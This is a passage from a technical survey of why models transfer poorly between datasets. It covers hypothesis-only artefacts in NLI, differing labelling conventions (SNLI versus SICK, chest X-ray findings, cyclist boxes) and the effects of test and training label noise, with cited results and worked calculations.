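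Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) found in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that models trained on MultiNLI rely more on the hypothesis than models trained on RTE, a dataset with weaker artefacts. They took pairs that a model had labelled as entailment or contradiction and replaced the premise with a random one. The two sentences are then unrelated, so the model should answer "neutral". Twelve models fine-tuned on MultiNLI changed their answer in 47% to 82% of cases, compared with 97% to 100% for models trained on RTE.

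Strong artefacts don't always lead models to rely on them. In SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, a model can answer most questions correctly from partial input, yet models trained on the full input responded in at least 97% of cases when one part was swapped for a random one. But a model that relies on word overlap would also pass this test, because random pairs share few words. Elazar and colleagues couldn't use the test on SNLI because so many captions mention a man or a woman that a random premise was neutral in only 70% of the 50 pairs they checked.

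Adding pairs with random premises to the training data raised one model's rate of changed answers on MultiNLI from 71.5% to 99.7% without lowering its accuracy of 89.3%. Elazar and colleagues found that adding examples to GPT-3's prompt improved its accuracy on MultiNLI but lowered its rate of changed answers from 93% to 62%.

### Datasets written by language models

Developers now often use language models instead of crowdworkers to write training data. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave three models from 2023 the instructions given to SNLI's crowdworkers and a third of SNLI's training premises. They then trained BERT on only the hypotheses the models wrote.

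| Source | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama 2 data | Tested on Mistral data | Tested on GPT-4 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama 2 data | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral data | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 data | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

*Accuracy of hypothesis-only BERT in per cent, from Proebsting and Poliak.*

Labels were far easier to predict from the models' hypotheses than from the workers'. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. A longer version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), reports that a classifier with access to just ten words exceeded 60% accuracy on every model-written dataset, but on SNLI it barely did better than always choosing the same label. Some of the words that helped predict the labels came from the example in the prompt.

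Hypothesis-only classifiers lose almost the same amount of accuracy in both directions, compared with classifiers trained on the target dataset. The loss is 8 points from SNLI to the GPT-4 data and 7 points from the GPT-4 data to SNLI. The raw scores, 88% and 65% respectively, differ by 23 points because the GPT-4 data is so easy to classify from the hypothesis, whichever dataset the classifier was trained on.

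The comparison with human workers isn't quite fair, as Proebsting and Poliak acknowledge. SNLI's workers were advised not to reuse the same sentence, but the language models wrote for each premise separately, so they could not follow such advice. The study also used a single prompt, and newer models or better prompts might produce fewer artefacts.

*SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, appears to be free of simple artefacts. Two language models that saw only its hypotheses had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. However, a model that calls nearly everything neutral could score this low even if the wording contained clues, because always giving the same answer scores only 16.7% when F1 is averaged over three equally common labels. Training a classifier on the dataset's own hypotheses is a stricter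 test.

Fine-tuning on SNLI can still make a more recent model less accurate on other NLI datasets. Stacey and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 10,000 SNLI pairs. Its accuracy rose from 85.0% to 92.5% on SNLI but fell from 64.8% to 59.6% on a group of harder NLI datasets and from 83.0% to 79.6% on a group of easier ones. Artefacts in SNLI and its particular way of applying the labels could each explain part of this.

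Replacing a small part of the SNLI pairs with short, simple ones that the model had written itself raised average accuracy on the easier group to 83.3% but lowered it to 58.8% on the harder group. About half of the gain came from SciTail, where accuracy rose by 9 points, while accuracy on MultiNLI rose by only about 1 point. Stacey and colleagues kept only pairs that received the same label in all eight attempts, and they did not measure how much the wording revealed about the label. Model-written data can improve transfer to some targets, but the experiment doesn't show whether it did so despite strong artefacts or because the filtered pairs had few.

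## Labels that mean different things in different datasets

A model can learn the labeling rule of its source dataset perfectly and still score badly on the target dataset, because the target's annotators followed a different rule. Suppose parked bicycles are labeled as cyclists in one dataset but not in another. A detector trained on the first will draw boxes around parked bicycles, and each of those boxes will count as an error on the second.

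### One scene or two

Bowman and colleagues use an example to explain why NLI needs a convention about whether two sentences describe the same event. They pair a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific with one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. If both describe the same event, they contradict each other, since a boat can't sink in two oceans at once. If they may describe different events, both can be true, and the pair is neutral.

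Labels can be odd whether or not annotators assume that both sentences describe the same event. If they don't assume it, they will find contradictions only between sweeping claims, such as "No boat has ever sunk in the Atlantic" and "A boat has sunk in the Atlantic". If they always assume it, unrelated sentences become contradictions. In Bowman and colleagues' example, one sentence reports Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court, and in the other the speaker mentions eating a sandwich at lunchtime. Entailment has the same problem, because "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" only if the city is New York.

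SNLI's labels assume that the premise and hypothesis describe the same scene. Workers wrote each hypothesis as another caption for the same photo, so if the premise mentioned a dog lying in the grass, a worker could assume that any dog in the hypothesis was the same one. The instructions gave pets sitting on a couch as a false caption for dogs running through a field, because the dogs can't run and sit at the same time. Under this rule, two captions that describe different activities usually contradict each other, even if neither contains a negation.

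The rule reduced the uncertainty but didn't remove it. When other workers checked a sample of the labels, they agreed least on neutral. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral.

### SICK's narrower contradictions

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis examined some of the SICK pairs that their SNLI-trained models got wrong and concluded that SICK uses a narrower notion of contradiction than SNLI, closer to logical contradiction. One pair describes a young child running over fallen leaves and a young child lying on a gravel road covered with dead leaves. BERT predicted "contradiction", which is correct by SNLI's rule, but SICK labels the pair neutral, presumably because there could be two children. BERT trained on MultiNLI made the same kind of error on a pair about a cowboy and a cowgirl on horseback.

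Labeling conventions don't explain other errors in the sample. BERT called "There is no one typing" and "Someone is typing on a keyboard" neutral, although they contradict each other under any convention. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis list 19 failures on SICK with both the label and the model's answer, and the model answered "contradiction" for a neutral pair in only six of them. The sample is tiny, but it shows that a narrower definition of contradiction can't be the whole explanation.

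An older result suggests these label differences matter a good deal. Bowman and colleagues trained an LSTM, a type of network common before BERT, on SNLI and tested it on SICK. It scored 46.7%, compared with 71.3% when trained on SICK. It labelled more of the neutral pairs "contradiction" than "neutral", so it got more than half of them wrong. Neutral pairs make up 56.7% of SICK's test set, so these errors account for more than 28 of the 53 percentage points between the network's score and a perfect one. Bowman and colleagues suspected subtle differences in how the two projects had presented the labelling task to workers.

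They then continued training the SNLI network on SICK's small training set, and its accuracy rose to 80.8%, well above the native score. Its SNLI training was therefore useful for SICK once it had some SICK examples to learn the labels from. Those examples also taught it SICK's typical constructions, so the improvement doesn't measure only the effect of learning SICK's labeling conventions.

SICK doesn't follow one rule consistently either, so a model can't learn one from its labels. Chen, Gao and Moss (2021) compare two of its pairs in *NeuralLog*. A man folding a tortilla and a man unfolding one are labelled neutral, while a man playing a guitar and a man not playing one are labelled a contradiction. Either label is reasonable, depending on whether the two sentences are about the same man, but the pairs have the same structure and should have the same label. Hu and colleagues found a similar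 split in the test set among pairs that differ in "man" and "woman", with at least 19 labelled neutral and at least 17 labelled contradiction.

### Mistakes and conventions in SICK's corrections

People correcting SICK have had to deal with both mistakes, which break the dataset's own rule, and differences of convention, where the annotators would defend their labels if asked again.

Hu and colleagues report that Aikaterini-Lida Kalouli and colleagues reviewed 3,016 of SICK's nearly 10,000 pairs in 2017 and 2018 and changed 409 labels, or 13.6%. They changed 198 from entailment to neutral, 190 from neutral to contradiction, 14 from neutral to entailment and 7 from entailment to contradiction. Some of the pairs changed from entailment to neutral were plainly mislabelled. For example, "A girl is on a jumping car" does not entail "One girl is jumping on the car". One of the pairs changed from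 neutral to contradiction describes two girls lying on the ground and two girls sitting on the ground, where neutral is right if the sentences describe different girls. The 190 changes of this kind, nearly half the total, moved SICK towards SNLI's rule. The team chose pairs by their form, such as those that differ in a single word, so the rate may differ in the rest of the dataset.

Two members of Hu's team checked the 409 changes and agreed with only 246. Careful readers should mostly agree about plain mistakes, so this suggests that many of the changes were matters of judgement. The team settled the disputed cases by discussion and tested systems on both the original version and their own corrected one.

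| System | Original SICK | Corrected SICK |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 86.74 | 85.00 |
| MonaLog | 77.19 | 81.66 |

*Accuracy in per cent, from Hu and colleagues.*

MonaLog applies fixed rules of logic, and its makers optimised it for the corrected labels, so its gain is unsurprising. BERT has to infer the rule from the training labels, and Hu and colleagues suspect that correcting only some of these labels made them less consistent. For example, a truck going down a hill and a truck going up a hill are now labelled a contradiction, while the tortilla pair, which nobody reviewed, is still labelled neutral.

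These corrections are too few to explain BERT's failure to transfer from SNLI to SICK. BERT scored 56.9% on 9,840 pairs. If all 409 changes turned errors into correct answers, its accuracy would rise to 61.1%, removing about 4 points of the 29.8-point shortfall. Even if a full review changed labels at the same rate and every change helped, the gain would be less than 14 points. However, a review that applied SNLI's rule throughout could change labels at a higher rate.

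### A relabelled SICK in Japanese

The closest thing to such a review is a Japanese version of SICK. For *Compositional Evaluation on Japanese Textual Entailment and Similarity*, Yanaka and Mineshima (2022) had a translator put all of SICK's sentences into Japanese, then collected new labels for all 9,927 pairs. They told the annotators that both sentences in each pair describe the same situation or event, which is SNLI's assumption.

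Three annotators labelled each pair. All three agreed on 70.1% of pairs, two agreed on 29.5%, and all three differed on 0.4%. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.65. The share of contradictions rose only from 14.7% to 16.3%, while entailments fell from 28.8% to 22.0%. Some of these changes come from the language. Japanese nouns usually have no plural form, so it may no longer be clear whether a sentence about one mushroom entails a sentence about several.

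On the Japanese sentences, a multilingual version of BERT scored 89.2% with the new labels and 85.2% with the original ones, a 4-point difference due to the labels alone. Yanaka and Mineshima describe the lower score as the result of testing against the original labels. But the totals in their error table match the new labels, so the model may instead have been trained on the original labels and tested on the new ones.

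SNLI was still a poor training source after the new instruction. A large Japanese RoBERTa model trained on a machine translation of SNLI scored 53.8% on the relabelled SICK, against a native score of 90.3%. The 36.5-point shortfall is larger than BERT's in English, although the models and languages differ.

The scores also show that most of the model's errors are on neutral pairs. Its recall (the share of pairs with a given label that it gets right) averages 69.3% over the three labels, much higher than its accuracy. This average counts each label equally, while accuracy depends mostly on neutral pairs, which make up 62% of the test set. Together, the two figures imply that the model gets only 31% to 35% of the neutral pairs right, and about 87% of the rest. It recognises most entailments and contradictions, but it gives one of those labels to about two-thirds of the pairs that people call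 neutral.

The annotators probably used a different rule from SNLI's workers, despite the similar instruction. They also rated how closely related the sentences in each pair were, from 1 to 5. Of the 3,859 pairs rated below 3, they labelled 3,688 neutral and only 165 contradictions. Two sentences about different people doing different things can both be true of one busy scene. SNLI's workers instead had to write a false caption themselves, and describing a different activity was an easy way to do that.

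Thin coverage would produce the same errors, since SNLI probably has few neutral pairs about unrelated activities. The two causes are hard to separate here because SNLI's workers used that kind of sentence for contradictions, which left few among the neutral examples.

A small amount of target data removes almost all of the shortfall. When Yanaka and Mineshima added the 4,500 relabelled SICK training pairs to the 533,000 translated SNLI pairs, the same model scored 89.0% on SICK, 1.3 points below the native score. It still scored 93.7% on the translated SNLI, down from 94.3%. One network can evidently fit both labelling conventions, perhaps by using cues in the sentences to detect which dataset a pair resembles.

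### Why a difference in convention can be directional

Datasets of abusive language are a simple example of how the asymmetry arises, because their makers have to decide what counts as abuse. In an invented set of 1,000 posts, 100 attack a group of people, 300 insult an individual and 600 do neither. A coarse dataset labels each post "abusive" or "acceptable". A fine dataset contains the same posts but splits "abusive" into "hate speech" and "insult". Suppose a model trained on either dataset learns its labels perfectly. The coarse model's answers then compare with the fine labels as follows.

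| Fine label | Coarse model answers "abusive" | Coarse model answers "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 100 | 0 |
| Insult | 300 | 0 |
| Acceptable | 0 | 600 |

*Number of posts in the invented example.*

To test the fine model on the coarse dataset, we can count both "hate speech" and "insult" as "abusive", and all 1,000 answers are correct. To test the coarse model on the fine dataset, we have to translate "abusive" into a single fine label. The best choice is "insult", which gives 900 correct answers and misses every case of hate speech. Both native scores are 100%, so the gap is 10 points whether we compare raw scores, drops or shortfalls. The coarse model may still represent the difference between the two kinds of post internally, but we would need examples with fine labels to recover it, just as Bowman and colleagues needed SICK's training set to adapt their network.

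Merging labels doesn't help when two datasets use the same names with different boundaries, as SNLI and SICK do. Suppose a third dataset, again with the same posts, reserves "abusive" for attacks on groups and counts insults as "acceptable". A model trained on either definition and tested on the other gets the 300 insults wrong, so accuracy is 70% both ways and there is no directional gap. However, the model trained on the broad definition raises false alarms, while the one trained on the narrow definition misses abuse.

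Accuracy depends on the direction of transfer when the disputed cases are more common in one dataset. If insults made up only 5% of the posts in the narrow dataset, the broad-trained model would score 95% there, while the narrow-trained model would still score 70% on the broad dataset. The model trained on the dataset with more disputed cases then transfers better, whichever definition that dataset uses.

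Different labeling conventions can explain why a model trained on SNLI fails on SICK, but they don't predict success in the other direction. A third of SNLI's pairs are contradictions, and many of them would be neutral under a narrower definition of contradiction, so a model trained on SICK should have trouble with SNLI too. None of the teams above tested this.

Ianatchkova (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning*, defines annotation shift as a change in the labels that annotators assign to the same underlying condition. She studied it in synthetic data and in X-rays of joints with osteoarthritis. When she trained models on each dataset and tested them on the other, she found that annotation shift produced characteristic asymmetries in the errors. These differed from the asymmetries caused by changes in how common the condition is or how the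 images were taken.

### Chest X-rays

In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) attribute poor transfer between hospitals more to labels than to images. They used more than 200,000 chest X-rays from four large public datasets to train networks to recognise up to 18 findings and test them across datasets.

Transfer depended strongly on the finding. It was best for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs, and worst for infiltration, a loose term for a hazy area in the lung. Cohen and colleagues describe performance on infiltration as "inverted" between a US dataset from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Spanish dataset PadChest. For pneumonia, the network trained on NIH data did poorly, and networks trained on other datasets did poorly on NIH data but well elsewhere.

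Cohen and colleagues argue that differences in scanners or patients don't explain the problem, because transfer works well for over half the findings and varies widely for the rest. Different severity thresholds at different hospitals are also an unlikely explanation, because their measure, AUC, depends only on ranking and would change little. A very low AUC suggests that the two sets of labels correspond to different features of the image.

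Other projects had already relabelled some of the NIH images. For pneumonia, the new labels agreed with the original ones at an F1 of only 10%. Two relabelling projects agreed better with each other, at 73% for lung opacity (any abnormally light area in the lung). But the pneumonia figure exaggerates how much doctors disagree, because Cohen and colleagues took a radiologist's lung opacity labels in the relabelled dataset and used them as pneumonia labels too. Opacity has many causes besides pneumonia, so the original and new labels did not mean exactly the same thing.

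The original NIH labels came from a program that extracts findings from radiologists' reports, so some of the disagreement could be error. Cohen and colleagues think such programs are not the main problem, because two of them, applied to the same reports from another hospital, differed on at most 0.6% of definite answers for any finding. Both programs could make the same mistakes, though, and neither can recover a finding the radiologist left out of the report.

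In a further experiment, they trained one network with a separate output for each combination of dataset and finding, and added a penalty to make the outputs for the same finding more similar. Some outputs, including those for masses, nodules and scarring, still differed between datasets. To fit the labels, the network apparently had to give different answers for the same visible features, depending on the dataset.

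Other causes are possible. Only 168 of the 30,805 NIH images that Cohen and colleagues used have a pneumonia label, so the NIH network may have had too few examples, though that doesn't explain why the other networks failed on NIH images. Shortcuts, such as the metal tokens in some hospitals' scans, can also affect some findings and not others. On hand-relabelled NIH images, transfer was good for collapsed lungs but very poor for fractures. The study makes a good case that labels matter, but it doesn't measure how much of the gap they cause.

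Cohen and colleagues advise against retraining a model on each hospital's own data to fix this, because the model may just learn local labelling habits. They suggest presenting a prediction as "NIH Pneumonia", for example, so doctors know whose definition it follows.

### What counts as a cyclist

In *Transferring Labels to Solve Annotation Mismatches Across Object Detection Datasets*, Liao, Acuna and colleagues (2024) compared labeling conventions across several datasets of driving scenes. In the dataset from the self-driving company Waymo, annotators draw one box around a rider and bicycle together, and ignore parked bicycles. In nuImages, annotators box every visible bicycle, including parked ones. Mapillary Vistas has separate labels for riders and bicycles. Matching up class names can't fix a difference in where annotators draw the boxes, and it helped only a little in the detector study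 by Chakraborty and colleagues.

Liao and colleagues had experts relabel a sample of images by Waymo's rule. In 150 nuImages images, the average number of boxes per image fell about 90%, from 1.42 to 0.14. In 125 Mapillary images, it fell from 2.11 to 0.87.

They then scored the original labels against the new ones, treating the original labels as a detector's output. Mean average precision was 24.3 out of 100 for nuImages and 11.1 for Mapillary. A detector that reproduced the original boxes exactly would get the same low scores on these images, even though it made no errors by its own dataset's rule.

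Their remedy is to convert the source's labels automatically before training. One part of their system is trained on the source and proposes boxes in the source's style on target images. A second part compares these boxes with the target's labels and learns which to keep, drop or reshape. It then applies the same changes to the source's labels. For cyclists, this raised the labels' agreement with the experts from 24.3 to 63.0 for nuImages and from 11.1 to 25.8 for Mapillary.

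To see whether converted labels make better training data, Liao and colleagues added the nuImages and Mapillary images to 3,649 training images from Waymo.

| Detector | Waymo images only | With original labels added | With converted labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 19.3 | 22.2 | 25.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 23.6 | 31.1 | 32.7 |

*Mean average precision for cyclists on Waymo, from Liao and colleagues.*

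The extra images helped even with unconverted labels, adding 2.9 points for YOLOv3 and 7.5 for Faster R-CNN. Converting the labels to Waymo's convention raised these gains to 5.8 and 9.1 points. Both detectors also trained on Waymo's own labels, so they had already seen that convention. Conversion would probably help more for a detector trained only on the source dataset, but Liao and colleagues did not test this.

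They also converted labels in only one direction for each pair of datasets. Their method depends on that choice because it assumes that the source's annotators boxed at least everything the target's annotators would have boxed, so conversion only has to remove or reshape boxes. The method can convert nuImages labels to Waymo's by deleting the boxes around parked bicycles. To convert in the other direction, it would have to add those boxes, but Waymo's labels don't record where the parked bicycles are.

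## Label noise

Annotators also misread sentences, press the wrong key or overlook objects in crowded photographs, which makes some labels wrong by the dataset's own rule. Such errors lower the scores of models that have learned the task properly if they are in the test set, and can change what a model learns if they are in the training set. Both effects can look like a directional gap, but only errors in the training set make a model transfer badly.

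### Errors in the test set

Suppose a task has two labels and a random share e of the test labels is wrong. A classifier with true accuracy a gets credit when both it and the label are right, and also when both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a = 0.95 and e = 0.10, this gives 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. Even a perfect classifier would score only 90%.

Suppose two datasets differ only in their test labels, which are all correct in one and 10% wrong in the other. Training on either dataset produces the same classifier, with a true accuracy of 95%.

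| Source | Tested on the clean set | Tested on the noisy set |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95 | 86 |
| Noisy | 95 | 86 |

*Accuracy in per cent.*

The raw transfer scores are 86 from clean to noisy and 95 from noisy to clean. The drop is 9 points in the first direction and −9 in the second, so the gap in drop is 18 points. The shortfall is zero in both directions because the native score on the noisy dataset includes the same label-noise penalty. The noisy dataset is harder by native score, although its inputs are exactly as easy as the clean dataset's.

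Test noise does distort the shortfall when there is a real one. The formula shrinks every difference between two classifiers by a factor of 1 − 2e, so with 10% errors a true shortfall of 10 points measures as 8. If the error rate is known, solving the formula for a recovers the true accuracy:

a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

### How many labels are wrong

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for errors in ten widely used datasets. They used confident learning, a method that flags a label when a model's predicted probabilities strongly favor a different one. Five crowdworkers then checked each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they checked only a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five confirmed it.

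| Dataset | Content | Wrong labels, at least |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54 |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 1.09 |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35 |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs, 256 classes | 1.54 |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90 |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90 |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 5.85 |
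| QuickDraw | Quick line drawings | 10.12 |

*Per cent of examples, from Northcutt and colleagues.*

These label errors are too few to explain the largest gaps in earlier sections. The audit confirmed 15 wrong labels among MNIST's 10,000 test images, while a network trained on house numbers misclassifies about 3,000 of those images.

The percentages are lower bounds, since the crowdworkers saw only flagged examples. When experts reviewed a random sample of unflagged ImageNet images, they found fault with 16% of the labels, which put the total nearer 20% than 6%. In more than half of these cases, the image showed both the labelled object and another one. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, counts such labels as correct and finds an error rate of 11.1% from a complete relabelling of the same 50,000 images. A second relabelling gives 15.7%, and the two agree on whether the original label is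 right for only 86% of images. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rule for what counts as an error. The errors are also concentrated in images that look hard. Of the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, 61% had a wrong label.

A dataset can be much noisier for one task than for another. FOLIO contains short stories with conclusions to judge as true, false or unknown, together with translations of the sentences into formal logic. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) found that 42.5% of the formulas in FOLIO's validation set were wrong, but only 8.4% of the true, false or unknown labels. With the corrected formulas, the translation accuracy of the language model Gemma 4 31B rose from 50.9% to 74.2%, and that of GPT-4o-mini from 48.4% to 61.5%. Part of the gain came from a corrected list of logical symbols that the models also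 received. The gap between the two models grew from 2.5 points to 12.7, so the errors had hidden most of it.

Random label errors lower the native score, but systematic ones can raise it because models can learn errors that follow a pattern. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letter and invoice. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) estimates that 10.5% of its labels are wrong, from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Yet the best published accuracy is 98.8%. If the test set has the same error rate, a model that always gave the correct category would score only 89.5%, so the best model must reproduce nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels. Duplication may contribute to this, since 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, perhaps with the same wrong label.

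A model trained elsewhere would therefore fall 9.3 points short of RVL-CDIP's native score even if it labelled every page correctly. But the dataset's makers never published category definitions, so Larson and Leach had to write their own. Some labels counted as errors may follow an unwritten convention.

### Errors that favour one label

Random errors in the training labels do little damage in principle. Let p be the true probability that a case is positive, given everything the model can see. If a random share e of all labels is flipped, the probability of a positive label becomes e + (1 − 2e)p. As long as e is below one half, this exceeds 0.5 exactly when p does, so the best decision stays the same for every case. But the model needs more data, because the noise multiplies the probability's distance from 0.5 by 1 − 2e. For borderline cases, it needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as much, which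 is 1.6 times as much at 10% noise and 25 times at 40%.

One-sided errors do change the best decision. Suppose annotators label 40% of the positives as negative and make no other mistakes. The probability of a positive label is then 0.6p, and a model trained on these labels calls a case positive only when

0.6p > 0.5, which means p > 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83.

A model trained on the noisy labels therefore rejects cases that are 80% likely to be positive. If half the cases in both datasets have p = 0.8 and half have p = 0.1, this model calls everything negative, while a model trained on clean labels calls the first half positive.

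| Source | Tested on the clean set | Tested on the noisy set |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85 | 71 |
| Noisy | 55 | 73 |

*Accuracy in per cent when 40% of positives in the noisy dataset have a negative label.*

The shortfall is 2 points from clean to noisy and 30 points from noisy to clean. The model trained on the noisy dataset gets the best possible score on its own test set, which is harder by native score, but fails on the easier, clean test set.

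Lowering the model's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 corrects this failure, because the noise multiplies every probability by 0.6. The scaling doesn't change the order of the cases, so a perfectly trained model's AUC on the clean set stays the same. If transfer is poor by accuracy but good by AUC, one-sided noise is a likely cause, although a difference in how common the positives are can have the same effect.

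Astronomers encounter this kind of noise when they train classifiers to separate real transients, such as exploding stars, from faults in the image. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes two training sets with controlled errors in which 15% and 25% of the examples labelled "bogus" were really transients. These mislabelled examples make up 13% and 20% of all the transients, which by the calculation above would move the threshold to 0.58 and 0.62. A common remedy is to drop the examples a model fits worst, but here that can also remove rare transients that were labelled correctly.

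The clearest test on real data comes from word sense disambiguation, the task of choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to relabel SemCor, the field's standard training set of 226,036 words in context. This changed 21.3% of the labels. They then retrained three older classifiers on the new labels, changing nothing else, and tested them against the original human test labels and two successively corrected versions.

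| Classifier | Original test labels | First correction | Second correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEM | 77.7 → 81.1 | 77.2 → 83.3 | 78.9 → 86.8 |
| ESCHER | 79.6 → 82.4 | 79.3 → 84.8 | 81.3 → 88.1 |
| ConSeC | 81.6 → 84.1 | 82.3 → 87.6 | 83.3 → 90.7 |

*Accuracy in per cent with the old and new training labels, from Philippov and colleagues.*

The second correction is weaker evidence, because GPT-5.5 also helped to choose which test labels people reviewed. The other sets of test labels predate the model, so the gains on them don't come only from agreement with GPT-5.5. The gains are about twice as large on the first correction as on the original labels. Random errors in a few per cent of the test labels would not halve a gain, so the original test labels probably share some of SemCor's mistakes.

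Those mistakes tend to favour a word's first listed sense, which is usually the most common. SemCor's annotators had chosen that sense in 73.7% of cases, and the relabelling reduced this to 68.1%. On the two test sets that GPT-5.5 had no part in, the retrained classifiers gained 11.7 to 17.6 points on words used in another sense and lost 0.5 to 3.3 points on words used in their first sense. Classifiers trained on the old labels had too high a threshold for the rarer senses, much as in the calculation.

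### Memorised errors

The claim that random noise leaves the best decision unchanged assumes that a model learns the overall proportions of the labels, but a large network can instead memorise each wrong label. In one setting of *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026), test accuracy under ordinary training on randomly corrupted image labels peaked at 91.1% and fell to 62.9% by the end of training.

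Memorising wrong labels can do more harm on the target than on the source. A wrong label contradicts the core features, so a network can fit it only by giving weight to incidental details of that example. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) analyses a linear model in which these weights matter little while the details vary as they did in training. If the details shift in the target, the small weights can add up to a wrong answer.

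They tested this by training more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a shortcut for the label. Among networks that fitted all their training labels, higher source accuracy went with higher target accuracy when the labels were clean, and with lower target accuracy when the noise level was 50%. The relation stayed positive for networks that had not fitted all the noisy labels, for example because training stopped early. Label noise can therefore also produce the inverse pattern that Teney and colleagues found in tissue images, in which case the model with the best source score would transfer poorly.

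Noise can also make a shortcut more attractive. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, compare two ways to fit n training examples completely. Suppose the shortcut gives the true label for a share γ of them, and a random share η of the labels is flipped. A network that uses the core feature has to memorise the ηn flipped examples. A network that uses the shortcut has to memorise the flipped examples that followed the shortcut and the unflipped ones that didn't:

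γηn + (1 − γ)(1 − η)n

A model that uses the shortcut must memorise n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η) more examples than one that uses the core feature. With 1,000 examples (n) and a shortcut that is right 99% of the time (γ), that is 10 more examples without label noise (η = 0) and only 5 more with 25% noise. Training tends to find the solution with the smallest weights, so if the shortcut itself takes less weight than the core feature, noise can lead the model to use the shortcut.

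On photographs of birds in which the background is a shortcut, 10% random noise in the training labels reduced an ordinarily trained model's accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of bird and background from 86.7% to 61.4%. On a dataset of faces labelled by hair colour, accuracy on the worst group fell from 88.1% to 63.1%. Qiao and Low saw less memorisation in the bird experiments than in their synthetic ones, so their calculation may not be the whole explanation.

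The two studies disagree about whether more data helps. In Qiao and Low's formula, the shortcut's disadvantage grows with n, and more data reduced the errors in their simulation. In Sanyal and colleagues' linear experiments, more noisy data improved accuracy on the source but lowered it on the target. However, Qiao and Low's target changed only how often each group of examples occurs, while Sanyal and colleagues' target also shifted the irrelevant details that the memorised labels depend on.

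### Whether some noise helps transfer

Some researchers suspect that label noise can improve transfer by weakening a model's reliance on features peculiar to the source dataset, and this is one proposed reason why some probes for deception transfer better than others. Random noise can't do this by changing the best classifier's decisions. When a shortcut and a core feature disagree, the best classifier follows whichever matches the label more often in such cases, and flipping labels at random doesn't reverse that majority. To change which feature it follows, the wrong labels would have to be concentrated in those cases.

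Noise might still help by changing the features a network learns. In *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) pretrained image networks on ImageNet with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels flipped, and on image–caption pairs with the same shares of captions swapped. They then adapted each network to new tasks with their own labels. In the in-distribution tests, the images for adaptation and testing came from the same dataset. In the out-of-distribution tests, a network adapted to photographs or sketches, for example, classified pictures in other styles.

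With only the last layer retrained, 5% or 10% label noise in pretraining improved average in-distribution accuracy over 14 datasets, and higher noise reduced it. Out-of-distribution accuracy fell steadily as noise increased, starting with the first 5%. Both effects shrank as more of the network was retrained. With full retraining, they nearly vanished for the smaller network, but the larger one still showed a clear difference. In object detection, the benefit of noise was tiny, with one detector scoring 38.6 instead of 38.5.

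Chen and colleagues attribute both results to the networks' features. Pretraining with some noise spreads the features over more independent directions, which a new classifier can use, but it also weakens the strongest directions, which seem to matter most for transfer. Errors confined to the ImageNet classes that match those in CIFAR-100 had similar effects. The largest pretraining set had about 27 million images, far fewer than commercial models use.

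There is evidence that a little noise in pretraining helps on new tasks, but in these experiments it hurts in the situation where it is claimed to help. Qiao and Low's results are also evidence against the claim, since noise increased reliance on the shortcut.

### Finding the wrong labels

Most detection methods look for labels to which a model assigns low probability, and they stop working once the model has memorised those labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly this happens on CIFAR-10 photographs with careless human labels, 39.4% of them wrong. After two passes over the data, a network's predictions differed from 39.5% of its training labels, almost exactly the true error rate. After 40 passes, they differed from 0.6%.

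Their own method uses the gradient, which describes how training on an example would change the network. Once the network has memorised a label, this change is very small but keeps most of its pattern, and the pattern for a cat labelled "dog" differs from the pattern for real dogs. The method flags an example if another label would fit its pattern better. On noisy human labels for CIFAR-10, it separated wrong from right labels after memorisation with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for methods based on the size of the error or the gradient.

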